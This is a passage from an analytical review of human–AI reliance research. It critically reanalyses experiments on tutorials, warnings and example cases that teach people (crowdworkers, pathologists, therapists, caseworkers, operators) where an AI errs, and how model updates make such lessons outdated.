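The share of failure cases works out to about 8% at work, compared with 33% in the experiment. If warnings raised people's accuracy on failure cases by 20 points, the overall score would rise by about 6.7 points in the experiment but only 1.5 points at work. Cabrera and colleagues explain that a realistic mix would have made the task too long. Including ten failure cases at a share of 8% would have required about 130 cases.

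The extra failures also made the stated accuracy wrong, because the AI was right on 22 of the 30 cases, or 73%. The researchers argue that this shouldn't affect the comparison because both AI groups read the same figure. But one group also saw warnings that partly corrected the figure, while the other had to discover from the cases that the AI was less accurate than stated. Comparing the warnings with a group that read "73%" would have been a harder test of them.

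### Lessons about a real AI

The traffic-light study by Mozannar and colleagues is the best test of a tutorial among these experiments. It used a real AI with real errors, and people looked at road photographs that the researchers had blurred to make the task difficult.

The table shows the results with standard errors. The last column but one counts how often people pressed the "use AI" button:

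| Condition | Accuracy | Use of the AI | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% ± 0.7 | – | – |
| People alone | 78.5% ± 1.7 | – | 5.4 |
| AI, no lessons | 77.2% ± 1.4 | 16.5% | 7.8 |
| AI after practice without descriptions | 80.4% ± 1.4 | 24.4% | 6.8 |
| AI after the full lessons | 82.6% ± 1.3 | 25.5% | 5.9 |
| AI with rules on the screen, no lessons | 81.4% ± 1.8 | 21.4% | 8.7 |
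| AI after the lessons, with rules on the screen | 79.9% ± 1.4 | 66.5% | 7.6 |

People who took the lessons were 5.4 points more accurate than people who used the AI without them. The p-value was 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The taught group also did better than the AI alone or people alone, which teams of people and AI often fail to do. The taught group was nearly two seconds faster per image than the untaught group.

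The untaught group had also seen the human-AI card, so this is direct evidence that lessons can help people more than a stated accuracy figure alone. The card included the AI's accuracy on several subgroups, but for those a user could easily recognise, it was close to the overall figure of 78%. The AI was right on 83% of images with no cars, 76% of those with few pedestrians and 75% of those taken by day or in overcast weather. The study doesn't show whether the lessons would have worked better than a card listing the ten taught regions with the AI's accuracy on each.

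The card also gave people's accuracy as 72%, but participants working alone reached 78.5%, about the same as the AI. Anyone who believed the card would have thought the AI was clearly more accurate than they were. Even so, participants who had not been taught pressed the button on only about one image in six.

### Practice compared with full lessons

The practice group, which got feedback on examples but no descriptions, shows how much of the improvement might come from the region descriptions and advice. Its score of 80.4% was between those of the other two groups. An approximate 95% interval for the difference between two groups is:

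difference ± 1.96 × √(first standard error² + second standard error²)

| Comparison | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full lessons and no lessons | 5.4 points | 1.7 to 9.1 |
| Practice and no lessons | 3.2 points | −0.7 to 7.1 |
| Full lessons and practice | 2.2 points | −1.5 to 5.9 |

Practice didn't significantly improve accuracy, which Mozannar and colleagues take as a sign that the full lessons gave people more than familiarity with the task. But a significant improvement in only one group isn't evidence that the two groups differ. The last row gives the direct comparison, and its interval includes zero, so the descriptions may have added several points or nothing. A study would need about 320 people per group, instead of 50, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 2.2 points.

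The groups also differed in other ways, which makes the last row harder to interpret. The practice examples came from regions found by another program. People in the full-lesson group also took the test twice, once with the rules on the screen and once without, in random order. About half of them had therefore already worked through images with the rules in view when they began the test without them, which gave them another look at the rules and more experience of the task than the practice group had.

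The lessons may also have made people better at finding traffic lights, since everyone who took them got feedback on blurred photographs. The researchers didn't check this by testing people without the AI afterwards. How often people used the AI suggests that better decisions about when to defer may not fully explain the improvement. After the lessons, people pressed the button on 9 more images in every 100. For those presses alone to produce 5.4 more right answers per 100 images, six in ten would have to be on images that people would otherwise have got wrong and the AI got right. That is a lot for people who were right more than three quarters of the time without lessons. This calculation is rough, because people could also have used the AI's answer without pressing the button, or pressed it less often when the AI was wrong. Practice raised the use of the button almost as much as the lessons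 did.

At the end, people described how they had decided when to use the AI, and the researchers had GPT-4 summarise their answers. According to the summary, people who had been taught tended to use the AI when they were unsure or when visibility was poor. Anyone could learn that habit from practice or already have it. The summary also mentions people who considered the type of road or the presence of cars, which sounds more like something they learned from the regions. GPT-4's summary can't show how many people did either.

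People who had the rules on the screen but no lessons scored 81.4%, which was higher than the untaught group's score, but not by a statistically significant amount. When taught people also had the rules on the screen, they pressed the button on two thirds of the images and scored 79.9%, close to the AI's own accuracy. They may have used the AI when advised to, without looking closely at the picture, although people who had the rules but no lessons pressed the button on only about a fifth of the images. The same taught people scored 82.6% without the rules on the screen. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that the lessons are sufficient on their own.

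## Experiments with language models

Alongside the traffic-light study, Mozannar and colleagues tested their tutorial with a chatbot, but it did not make people more accurate. Stringham and colleagues later taught the same descriptions to other people, asked them to predict the chatbot's errors, and reported a large improvement. Both results could be true, because people can know more about an AI and still give the same answers, but the evidence for the improvement is weaker than it first appears.

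### The exam tutorial

Mozannar and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo and 150 questions from each of 14 exam subjects. Participants saw a question with four possible answers, the chatbot's choice and its one-sentence explanation. The taught group first took seven lessons. Everyone answered 15 questions in each condition, and everyone had seen the human-AI card, so the untaught group already knew the chatbot's overall accuracy. The ± figures are standard errors:

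| Condition | Accuracy | Use of the "use AI" button | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 72.9% ± 0.6 | – | – |
| People alone | 52.8% ± 2.2 | – | 30.6 |
| AI, no lessons | 75.0% ± 1.7 | 40.0% | 23.6 |
| AI after the lessons | 74.4% ± 1.7 | 40.6% | 21.0 |
| AI after the lessons, with rules on the screen | 73.7% ± 1.8 | 34.5% | 22.9 |
| AI with rules on the screen, no lessons | 69.8% ± 1.8 | 34.2% | 29.5 |

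People who took the lessons were 0.6 points less accurate than people who didn't. The approximate 95% interval for the effect is:

−0.6 ± 1.96 × √(1.7² + 1.7²) = −5.3 to 4.1 points

This makes a gain as large as the 5.4 points in the traffic-light study unlikely, but the lessons could still have helped by two or three points, or done some harm.

The effects in the two studies differ by 6 points, with an approximate interval of 0 to 12. This is borderline evidence that the lessons worked better for traffic lights than for chatbots, and too little to conclude that such tutorials work for images but not for chatbots.

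Button presses seem to be a poor measure of how much people relied on the chatbot. If people had pressed the button on a random 40% of questions and answered the rest as well as they did alone, they would have scored about 61%, but the untaught group scored 75%. That group either chose very well when to press it, or often read the chatbot's answer and entered it themselves.

People who saw the rules on the screen without taking the lessons did worst of all the groups with an AI. They were 5.2 points less accurate than the untaught group and took about six seconds longer per question. Mozannar and colleagues call the drop in accuracy weakly significant, but the p-value after correction for multiple comparisons was 0.101, above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the traffic-light study, the group with the same kind of help scored higher than the untaught group. The drop may therefore be due to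 chance, though designers should still test on-screen advice before giving it to users.

### Why the lessons may not have helped

Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons failed partly because the chatbot was so much better than the participants, with a gap of 20 points. A rough calculation supports this. The card put people's accuracy at about 50%. Suppose that was true in every subject, and that the chatbot was right on 43% of questions in each of its five weak subjects, as it was in machine learning. If the test covered all 14 subjects equally, deciding the weak ones alone would have gained people:

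(50 − 43) × 5/14 = 2.5 points over always deferring

The group that received no tutorial was already 2.1 points more accurate than the chatbot. The average participant had little to gain from learning which subjects the chatbot was weak in, though people who knew a lot about one of those subjects could have gained more.

The chatbot's explanations may also have made the lessons unnecessary. Mozannar and colleagues found many that expressed uncertainty. In one, the chatbot wrote that the options gave no clear answer about what happens after a tree's petals drop. In another, it wrote that the question didn't specify which president. These explanations warn readers about the exact question in front of them, which is more useful than a rule about a whole subject.

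Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. Hiding the chatbot's explanations from half of each group would have tested the second. The human-AI card may have helped the untaught group too. Mozannar and colleagues suggest the card as a reason that people with the AI did at least as well as the AI alone. Inaccurate region descriptions, discussed earlier, are another possibility.

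### The same descriptions and a different measure

Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people from their own network these descriptions of the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses. Before and after the lessons, participants saw the same 20 questions and recorded for each whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain. They did not have to answer the questions themselves.

After the lessons, 18 of the 20 people scored higher (p = 0.0009). Cohen's d, the average change divided by a standard deviation, was 0.88, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. With only 20 people, the size of the improvement is uncertain. The p-value implies a 95% interval from about half to one and a half times the observed gain.

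People without graduate-level training in computer science gained 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 for the others. Stringham and colleagues take this as a sign that people who know less about language models benefit more. That seems likely, but the whole group had only 20 people. Some people still did badly after the lessons, with scores as low as 0.25.

The effect varied greatly by subject. Scores rose in nine of the 14 subjects, fell in four and stayed the same in one. The table shows some of them:

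| Questions | Before the lessons | After the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| High-school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| High-school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Questions that fit no description | 0.00 | 0.63 |

The descriptions mentioned every subject that improved except business ethics, and none of the four that got worse. Stringham and colleagues think learners matched questions in these four subjects to the wrong description. For example, learners had read that the chatbot did well on questions related to sociology, and may have assumed that this included moral scenarios. They expected it to fail on 16 of the moral-scenario questions before the lessons, but on only three afterwards.

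In this case, the tutorial appears to have taught people to trust the chatbot where it was wrong. That is a more serious side effect than forgetting a rule, because these people had been suitably cautious before the tutorial. It might help to add a contrasting case to the sociology lesson, such as a moral scenario that the chatbot got wrong.

The opposite may have happened with machine learning and statistics. Learners had read that the chatbot was bad at questions involving quantitative calculations, and they became less likely to predict that it would succeed in either subject. Their scores fell, so the chatbot apparently answered most of these test questions correctly. But it was right on only 43% of machine-learning questions in the larger collection, so learners may have lost marks for a belief that was true of machine learning as a whole.

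### Questions that fit no description

Stringham and colleagues explain in their appendix that, on the five added questions that matched none of the descriptions, people had to recognise that none applied. The right response was apparently "uncertain", whether or not the chatbot had answered correctly. These questions therefore tested whether people knew when the lessons didn't apply, not whether they could predict the chatbot's errors.

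Before the lessons, the average score on these questions was zero. This is hardly surprising, since nobody could know that no description applied before reading the descriptions. Afterwards it was 0.63. If five of the 20 questions were of this kind, they alone raised the overall score by:

(5/20) × 0.63 ≈ 0.16

The average gain for all 20 people must lie between the 0.11 and 0.20 reported for the two backgrounds, so answers to the other 15 questions can have changed the overall score by only about −0.05 to +0.04. Averaged over those 15 questions alone, the change is roughly −6 to +6 percentage points.

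So most or all of the reported improvement may come from questions that people could not have scored on before the lessons. On the other questions, large gains in subjects such as global facts may have nearly cancelled out large losses in subjects such as moral scenarios. This is a reconstruction from rounded averages, and separate scores for the two kinds of question would confirm or refute it.

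Stringham and colleagues also don't state exactly how they marked the other 15 questions. They describe the measure as predicting when the chatbot is likely to be wrong, but they write in an appendix caption that they judged answers "based on the onboarding". If they compared responses with the taught advice, a high score shows that people learned the advice. If they compared responses with the chatbot's actual answers, a high score shows that the advice helped people predict errors.

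### How far the two results go

Mozannar and colleagues found that seven lessons did not give their participants a large advantage over people who had only the card. They didn't ask anyone to predict errors, so the lessons may still have taught people something. The lessons might also help people who know more about the subjects, or people using a chatbot that gives no explanations.

Stringham and colleagues found that people responded differently after the lessons, and much better in several subjects. The rise from 0.13 to 0.87 on global facts is hard to explain by practice alone. But the study had no untaught group and no group that was told only the chatbot's accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the overall change came from the lessons, or whether a short table of the chatbot's accuracy by subject would have worked as well.

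The study also provides no evidence of better final decisions, because nobody had to give a final answer. An experiment could connect predictions to decisions by asking each person to predict whether the chatbot is right and then answer the question. If the lessons improved the predictions but not the answers, the descriptions would not be the reason the answers failed to improve.

Both studies taught people where GPT-3.5-turbo makes mistakes, and OpenAI has long since replaced that model. The results are still evidence about how people learn, but the lessons are too outdated to reuse.

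### How people generalise from a chatbot's answers

The mistake about moral scenarios is an example of a wider problem, which is that people who see a chatbot succeed at one thing have to guess what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured these guesses. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimates. The researchers collected 18,972 such responses on questions from 79 tasks, including the exam subjects used in the tutorials.

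Most random pairs of questions didn't change people's estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small and older language model, to pick pairs that were likely to change them. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple method that used only whether the model's earlier answer was correct.

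BERT predicted that people would be more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average probabilities of 46% and 32%. The difficulty of the question also seems to matter. People's expectations for a hard chemistry question barely change when a model answers an easy question about colours correctly, but if it gets the easy question wrong, they expect it to fail on the chemistry too.

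This is a sensible way to judge a person, but it can go wrong with a language model. Vafa and colleagues give three cases where people saw Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, answer one question correctly and wrongly expected it to answer another:

- It worked out an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic.
- It tracked football players as they swapped positions but failed on an almost identical problem.
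- It answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but couldn't identify which of two short stories described something clearly wrong.

In the last case, people expected knowledge of moral philosophy to carry over to moral scenarios, much as the learners in Stringham and colleagues' tutorial had expected skill in sociology to do.

When people guess what a model can do from what they have seen it do, a more capable model can be less accurate in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a better one that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users of the first model soon learn to give it only arithmetic, and it gets every question right. Users of the second see that it can do advanced calculus and give it all three kinds of question. If each kind is equally common, it gets only two thirds of them right.

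To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared people's estimated beliefs with the models' answers. Their score for one question is:

belief, if the model is right

α × (1 − belief), if the model is wrong

They add up the scores and divide by the highest possible total. A larger α gives more weight to wrong answers and corresponds to a user who needs to be more confident before she relies on the model. She needs to be 50% sure when α = 1 and 99% sure when α = 99.

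| Model | Score at 50% | Score at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about the most capable models, and that this matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

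The conclusion is plausible, but the differences at the 99% threshold are tiny. The score there depends almost entirely on the wrong answers, and the figures mean that people gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca a slightly over 60% chance of being right on questions the models got wrong. The table has no margins of error and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the order of the models could partly be due to chance.

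The low scores for every model are more informative. Someone who answered "50%" to every question would score 0.5 at the lower threshold, and even GPT-4 reached only 0.569. People evidently learn very little about where a model will fail from seeing one answer. However, BERT estimated the beliefs used in this comparison, and nobody had to decide whether to use a real model.

Vafa and colleagues didn't try to correct people's guesses, but they suggest this for future research. Their method could still help tutorial designers. Before using an example, a designer could show it to a few people and ask what else they now expect the AI to get right or wrong. If a sociology question made people trust the AI on moral scenarios, it would need a warning beside it.

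### Watching an AI tool fail

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how seeing an AI succeed and fail over a series of tasks affects people's later use of it. They had 577 American adults watch a tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for half of the participants and on the most complex for the others. Participants predicted each result before seeing it, and then saw a summary that included the share of errors.

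They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this procedure, a person's best bid is the amount she expects to earn.

| Errors out of ten | Average bid | Expected reward at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
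| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People bid only slightly less after seeing more errors. The expected reward fell by 20 cents between the first row and the last, while the average bid fell by 6 cents. Participants had reasons not to match the last column exactly, since they had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have disliked the risk of losing money. Still, they seem to have been too cautious about a tool that had just succeeded nine times out of ten.

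The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more, because a person who can draw a complex diagram can also draw a simple one. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In an unplanned analysis, the effect was larger among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. After seeing five failures on simple diagrams, they bid 9 cents less than people who often followed the subject.

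These averages show how much people relied on the tool overall. A tutorial would also need to make people bid less on the kind of diagram that had failed and more on the other kind, and the averages can't show whether they did.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that two things affect how people react to an AI's uneven abilities: whether the errors fall where people expect them, and how clearly people can see the pattern. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know exactly what it can do. If this is right, a tutorial could make up for a surprising pattern by explaining it. The researchers propose telling some participants about the tool's error patterns in a later experiment, which would come close to testing a tutorial.

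### Failure patterns in newer assistants

A newer tutorial would have to describe different weaknesses. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collected users' own accounts of their conversations with language models, and users reported failures in 32.0% of coding and debugging requests but 11.8% of mathematical ones. Mathematics was one of the main weaknesses in the GPT-3.5-turbo lessons. The comparison is very rough, because some categories contained as few as five cases and users can only report failures they notice. One student who asked for help with a mathematics problem wrote "It was extremely helpful! I got my answer", which doesn't show that the answer was right.

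AI agents that carry out whole tasks need a different kind of description. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) gave participants cards that each named a type of agent failure, defined it and illustrated it with a short scenario. The cards resemble a lesson in format, but the questions that followed were about participants' opinions and experiences, such as whether they had met the failure before. To find out whether such cards work as lessons, researchers would have to give people new tasks and ask which ones the agent will get wrong.

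## Evidence from clinicians, caseworkers and machine operators

Most people in the experiments so far were online workers doing an unfamiliar task for a small payment. David Sontag, one of the researchers behind the traffic-light and exam tutorials, suggested in MIT News that doctors might one day have to take similar training before making treatment decisions with an AI's help. Lessons could work better or worse for experts, who have more to gain from knowing where the AI is weak but may already spot many of its mistakes and may be too busy to apply a rule.

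Lessons for professionals also differ in how specific they are. Some teach only that the AI can fail and should be checked, which can only make people more careful everywhere. Others teach where it fails, so people know where checking is most useful. None of the studies below compared specific lessons with simply telling people the AI's accuracy, so they can't show whether professionals need more than that figure.

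### What pathologists and therapists ask for

For *Hello AI* (2019), Cai, Winter and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists (doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples) before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know how good the AI was overall and on cases that people find hard. They also asked whether it used the patient's history, whose diagnoses it had learned from, whether it tended to grade cancers too severely or too mildly, and what its developers had designed it to do well.

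Pathologists also needed to be warned about mistakes that no human would make. For example, an AI may draw a line through a single gland and label one half cancerous and the other half not. A pathologist who sees this without warning may stop trusting the AI even where it is reliable.

Therapists who treat stroke patients had similar requests. *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten of them, who ranked three kinds of explanation for people starting to use an AI. Similar past cases got the most support (36.7%), closely followed by an explanation of what would have changed the AI's answer (35.0%). The therapists also wanted to know how much human therapists had agreed on each past case.

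These interviews show what professionals want but not whether it would improve their decisions. In the hotel-review experiments described earlier, the tutorial that most people found useful gave them no significant advantage over untrained people.

### A rule for grading prostate cancer

Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, describe how a team at Google turned the pathologists' requests into a set of slides. The usual accuracy measures didn't help much, because the pathologists didn't know their own accuracy on each kind of case and so couldn't tell when the AI was likely to do better. The team therefore compared the AI with general pathologists. One of the AI's main advantages was in telling grade group 1, the mildest cancers, from grade group 2.

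The slides turned this into a rule that a pathologist who is unsure between the two groups should consider the AI's answer carefully if it is group 1, to avoid grading the cancer too high. The rule teaches a specific strength of the AI, so it mainly addresses underreliance. Unlike the subgroup figures on the traffic-light card, it is also easy to apply, because a pathologist knows when she is unsure and can see the AI's answer.

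The team couldn't answer every request at first. For example, pathologists wanted to know how the AI did on crushed tissue, but nobody had labelled the crushed samples, and expert labels are expensive. The team added more detailed labels only when the AI's accuracy stopped improving and the developers wanted to find its weak points. These labels then helped both to improve the AI and to describe its weaknesses to users.

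In the study that followed, 20 pathologists read the lesson's slides and then graded biopsies with and without the AI over eight weeks. They were given a short summary of the slides each week. Their grades agreed with specialists' grades significantly more often when they had the AI. Everyone had read the slides, so this result shows the effect of the AI rather than the effect of the lesson.

Afterwards, 17 of the pathologists answered questions about the slides, and nine of them brought up the rule. Cai and colleagues compared their accuracy with that of the other eight:

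| Pathologists | Without the AI | With the AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the rule | 71% | 78% | 7 points |
| Did not mention it | 69% | 72% | 3 points |

The two groups differed significantly with the AI (p = 0.003) but not without it (p = 0.48), which makes it less likely that the first group were simply better pathologists. They may still have paid more attention to the AI in general, or have remembered the rule because they happened to see more cases where it helped. Cai and colleagues made the comparison only after seeing the data, and they acknowledge that it can't establish a cause. They also didn't directly test the most relevant number, the 4-point difference between the two groups' gains. Separate results for grade groups 1 and 2 would also help, because the rule should make little difference to more severe cancers.

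The study is one of the few to follow people over weeks of work. Even with weekly reminders, about half of the pathologists didn't mention the rule when asked what they had found most memorable or useful, though some may still have remembered it. One pathologist found the slides hard to absorb without seeing the tool in use. A designer could let people try the AI briefly before teaching them the rule.

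### Similar cases for stroke therapists

Lee and colleagues then tested whether similar past cases help therapists decide when to rely on an AI. Sixteen therapists watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink, and judged the quality of the movement. An AI gave its own judgement with a confidence score, and a chart showed the three measurements that had most influenced that judgement.

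Each therapist worked both with this system alone and with a version that added similar cases. The second version showed the most similar cases in the AI's training data, five by default, with the AI's result on each and how far human therapists had agreed. In each condition, the therapists judged eight videos without the AI and then again with it. The researchers chose the videos so that the AI was right on four and wrong on four. The table gives the therapists' F1 scores before and after they saw the AI's answer:

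| Videos | Chart only | Chart and similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81 → 78 | 86 → 84 |
| AI right | 84 → 88 | 87 → 88 |
| AI wrong | 79 → 68 | 86 → 79 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the similar cases improved therapists' reliance on the AI, because its wrong answers lowered their scores by 7 points with them and 11 points without them. But the therapists' scores on those videos already differed by 7 points between the two conditions before they saw the AI's answers, so the 4-point difference between the drops could easily be due to chance. The AI's right answers also helped less when therapists had similar cases, raising scores by 1 point instead of 4. The therapists may have given the AI less weight whether it was right or wrong.

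By another measure, the therapists agreed with the AI's right answers equally often in both conditions and rejected slightly more of its wrong ones with the similar cases. They made the right choice 89.6% of the time with the similar cases and 88.9% in the other condition. This difference is 0.7 points in the paper's results, though its discussion gives 2.7. With 16 therapists and eight videos each, 0.7 points is about one decision.

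The AI's F1 scores were 82% and 77% on the two aspects of movement it judged, so a test in which half its answers are wrong exaggerates the value of caution. Suppose that the AI is right on 80% of cases at work. Treating F1 scores as if they could be averaged gives a rough estimate of the AI's effect on the therapists' scores:

chart only: (0.8 × 4) − (0.2 × 11) = +1.0 point

chart and similar cases: (0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 7) = −0.6 points

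The version with similar cases could then be slightly worse. Both estimates are close to zero and come from a very small study, so neither version is clearly better. The therapists worked faster with the similar cases, taking 45 seconds per judgement instead of 60.

This training was specific to one patient at a time. Therapists got new examples for each video and no general rule they could apply to other patients, so the study is closer to the experiments with warnings beside each case than to those with full lessons. It also had no condition in which therapists got only an accuracy figure.

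### Caseworkers and predictions without a clear right answer

Child welfare workers read reports about children and decide whether to investigate their families. Some agencies give workers a risk score from software. For *Sibyl* (2021), researchers watched 19 specialists in three teams work through simulated cases. The teams had a score from 1 to 20 that reflected how likely the child was to be removed from home within two years. One team said it didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately. Workers like these need to know what an AI predicts before a lesson about its errors can help them.

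It is also hard to tell when such a score is wrong. As with the hospital readmission forecasts, help from a caseworker may prevent the outcome the software predicted. And a worker deciding what to do today cares about the child's safety rather than a removal two years from now. A designer has to decide what the right answer is before listing the software's errors or looking for error regions.

*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection to earlier research on training and proposes a different aim, "critical use", which is the ability to weigh an AI's prediction against knowledge that the person has and the AI lacks. In a randomised online experiment, novices practised screening reports with an AI, quickly and with no real child at risk. They came to disagree with the AI in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers. They explained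 their decisions using written accounts of the cases, which the AI didn't have.

The novices learned to look for information that the AI was missing, which is more specific than learning that it can fail. Nobody had to define groups of cases for them, which is an advantage where no reliable list of errors exists. But *Training Towards Critical Use* measures whether novices decide like experienced workers, so it leaves open whether they decide well and whether children or families would be better off.

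*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) analyzes records from a child abuse hotline. Less experienced workers followed the risk score more closely than senior workers did. Senior workers were also far more likely to send a report for investigation, even when the score and other details of the case were similar. A novice who learned to decide like a senior worker might protect more children, but might also put more families through needless investigations.

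A trial can measure some of these consequences directly. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial (N = 4,681) of giving workers a risk-scoring tool as they decided which reports to investigate. Access to the tool reduced hospital stays related to maltreatment, especially in disadvantaged groups. The trial didn't test a lesson about the tool's errors, but researchers could randomise lessons in the same way and count the same outcome. They might need a much larger sample, since a lesson would probably have a smaller effect than the tool.

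### Operators who met failures in training

The clearest comparison of a general lesson with a more specific one comes from older research on industrial automation. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and listed the steps to repair it. The students first spent four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day, they learned to use the aid and were tested.

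All the students heard the general lesson that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. The other half saw the aid handle all ten correctly. In the 100-minute test, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last.

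| Measure | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The groups were tiny (the percentages in the second row fit 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11), but the difference is large enough to be statistically significant (p < 0.01). A warning alone left most people unprepared for the first missed alarm. By the second, the group with only a warning had almost caught up, probably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. The training mainly helped people notice the first failure, which in a real spacecraft could be the one that matters most.

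The students who saw failures in training checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the other students did. Both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, and 74% of all participants followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, with almost no difference between the groups. If seeing a less reliable aid had simply made the first group trust it less overall, they should also have checked its diagnoses more carefully.

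An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the reverse pattern. After the aid gave wrong diagnoses in training, people checked its diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. Together, the two experiments suggest that people can learn about one weakness without losing trust in everything else the machine does, but that a tutorial gives little protection against the kinds of failure it leaves out. However, the groups were small, so the experiments could have missed a modest effect on the kind of checking that the training didn't target.

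These lessons were less specific than a lesson about an error region, because they taught students that the alarm could fail but not which faults it would miss. The students therefore had to watch the readings all the time. Students who had seen missed alarms checked about a third more readings per minute than the others. If the alarm had missed only leaks, for example, a lesson about leaks could have let them check fewer readings.

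Checking the readings isn't always enough. About 20% of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading needed to tell that it was wrong. They may have needed help interpreting the readings more than another reminder to check them.

Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic about training in general. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, they conclude that novices and experts alike check automation too little, that simple practice doesn't overcome this, and that training or instructions can't prevent people from following bad automated advice. This is consistent with the spacecraft experiment, where training greatly reduced one kind of error but didn't eliminate it.

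The review also finds that people neglect to check automation when they have several tasks to do at once. The engineering students had to manage the faults while recording a reading every minute and responding to a symbol that appeared at unpredictable times. In most of the tutorial experiments, people answered one question at a time and had no other tasks. A busy clinician or caseworker may therefore apply a rule less often than those experiments suggest, even if she remembers it.

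## Keeping the lessons correct when the AI changes

A rule that people remember and apply correctly can still become wrong, because it describes the mistakes of one version of an AI. The next version may make different mistakes, just as models from different companies do.

In the earlier example with 2,000 cases, the AI was right on 95% of type A and 35% of type B, and people were right on 70% of both. After a perfect tutorial, they deferred to the AI only on type A, and team accuracy was 88.75%. Now suppose an update makes the AI right on 90% of type B. People who still ignore the AI on type B would get 350 of the 500 type B cases right, when they could get 450 by deferring. Their accuracy would be 20 points lower on type B and 5 points lower overall than if they deferred. A new colleague who skipped the tutorial and always defers would score 93.75%, compared with 88.75% for people who still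 follow the tutorial.

An update can also create an error region where people have learned to defer. Suppose the same update lowers the AI's accuracy from 95% to 40% on 300 of the type A cases, called type C here:

| Version | AI alone | Team with the old lesson | Team with a correct lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 88.75% | 88.75% |
| Better on type B | 93.75% | 88.75% | 93.75% |
| Better on type B, worse on type C | 85.5% | 80.5% | 90% |

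In the last row, the AI is 5.5 points more accurate than the original, but people who follow the old lesson are 8.25 points less accurate than before.

People may be slow to notice either change. Those who ignore the AI on type B have little reason to look at its answers, and they will accept its mistakes on type C until they learn the right answers. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) also suggests that a user who has seen an AI do well may keep high expectations of it even when the next task is quite different.

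### A more accurate AI and a less accurate team

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested such updates with the Marvin game. (The paper is a shorter version of *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, from the same year.) Marvin was right about 80% of the objects at first. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised this to 85%. Players got one of three updates:

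- Marvin's errors stayed in the same region.
- The region shrank, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, so he made no new errors.
- The region moved, so he made errors on objects he used to get right.

Players did better after the region shrank. After it moved, they did worse than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn a new rule. Their performance later settled again.

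The payments help explain the drop. Suppose a player knows the original region, and Marvin fails on every object in it and nowhere else. She accepts his verdict on the other 80% of objects and earns 3.2 cents per object on average. If the region shrinks and she keeps her old rule, she still earns 3.2 cents. If the errors all move to objects she trusts him on, she earns:

(0.65 × 4) − (0.15 × 16) = 0.2 cents

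In the game, a wrong verdict lost players four times as much as a right one earned, so a similar update would do less harm where the penalty for mistakes is smaller. But players got feedback after every round, and people at work often relearn more slowly. None of the players had taken a tutorial, so the experiment can't show how long people would keep following an outdated rule they had been taught.

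### Measuring compatibility

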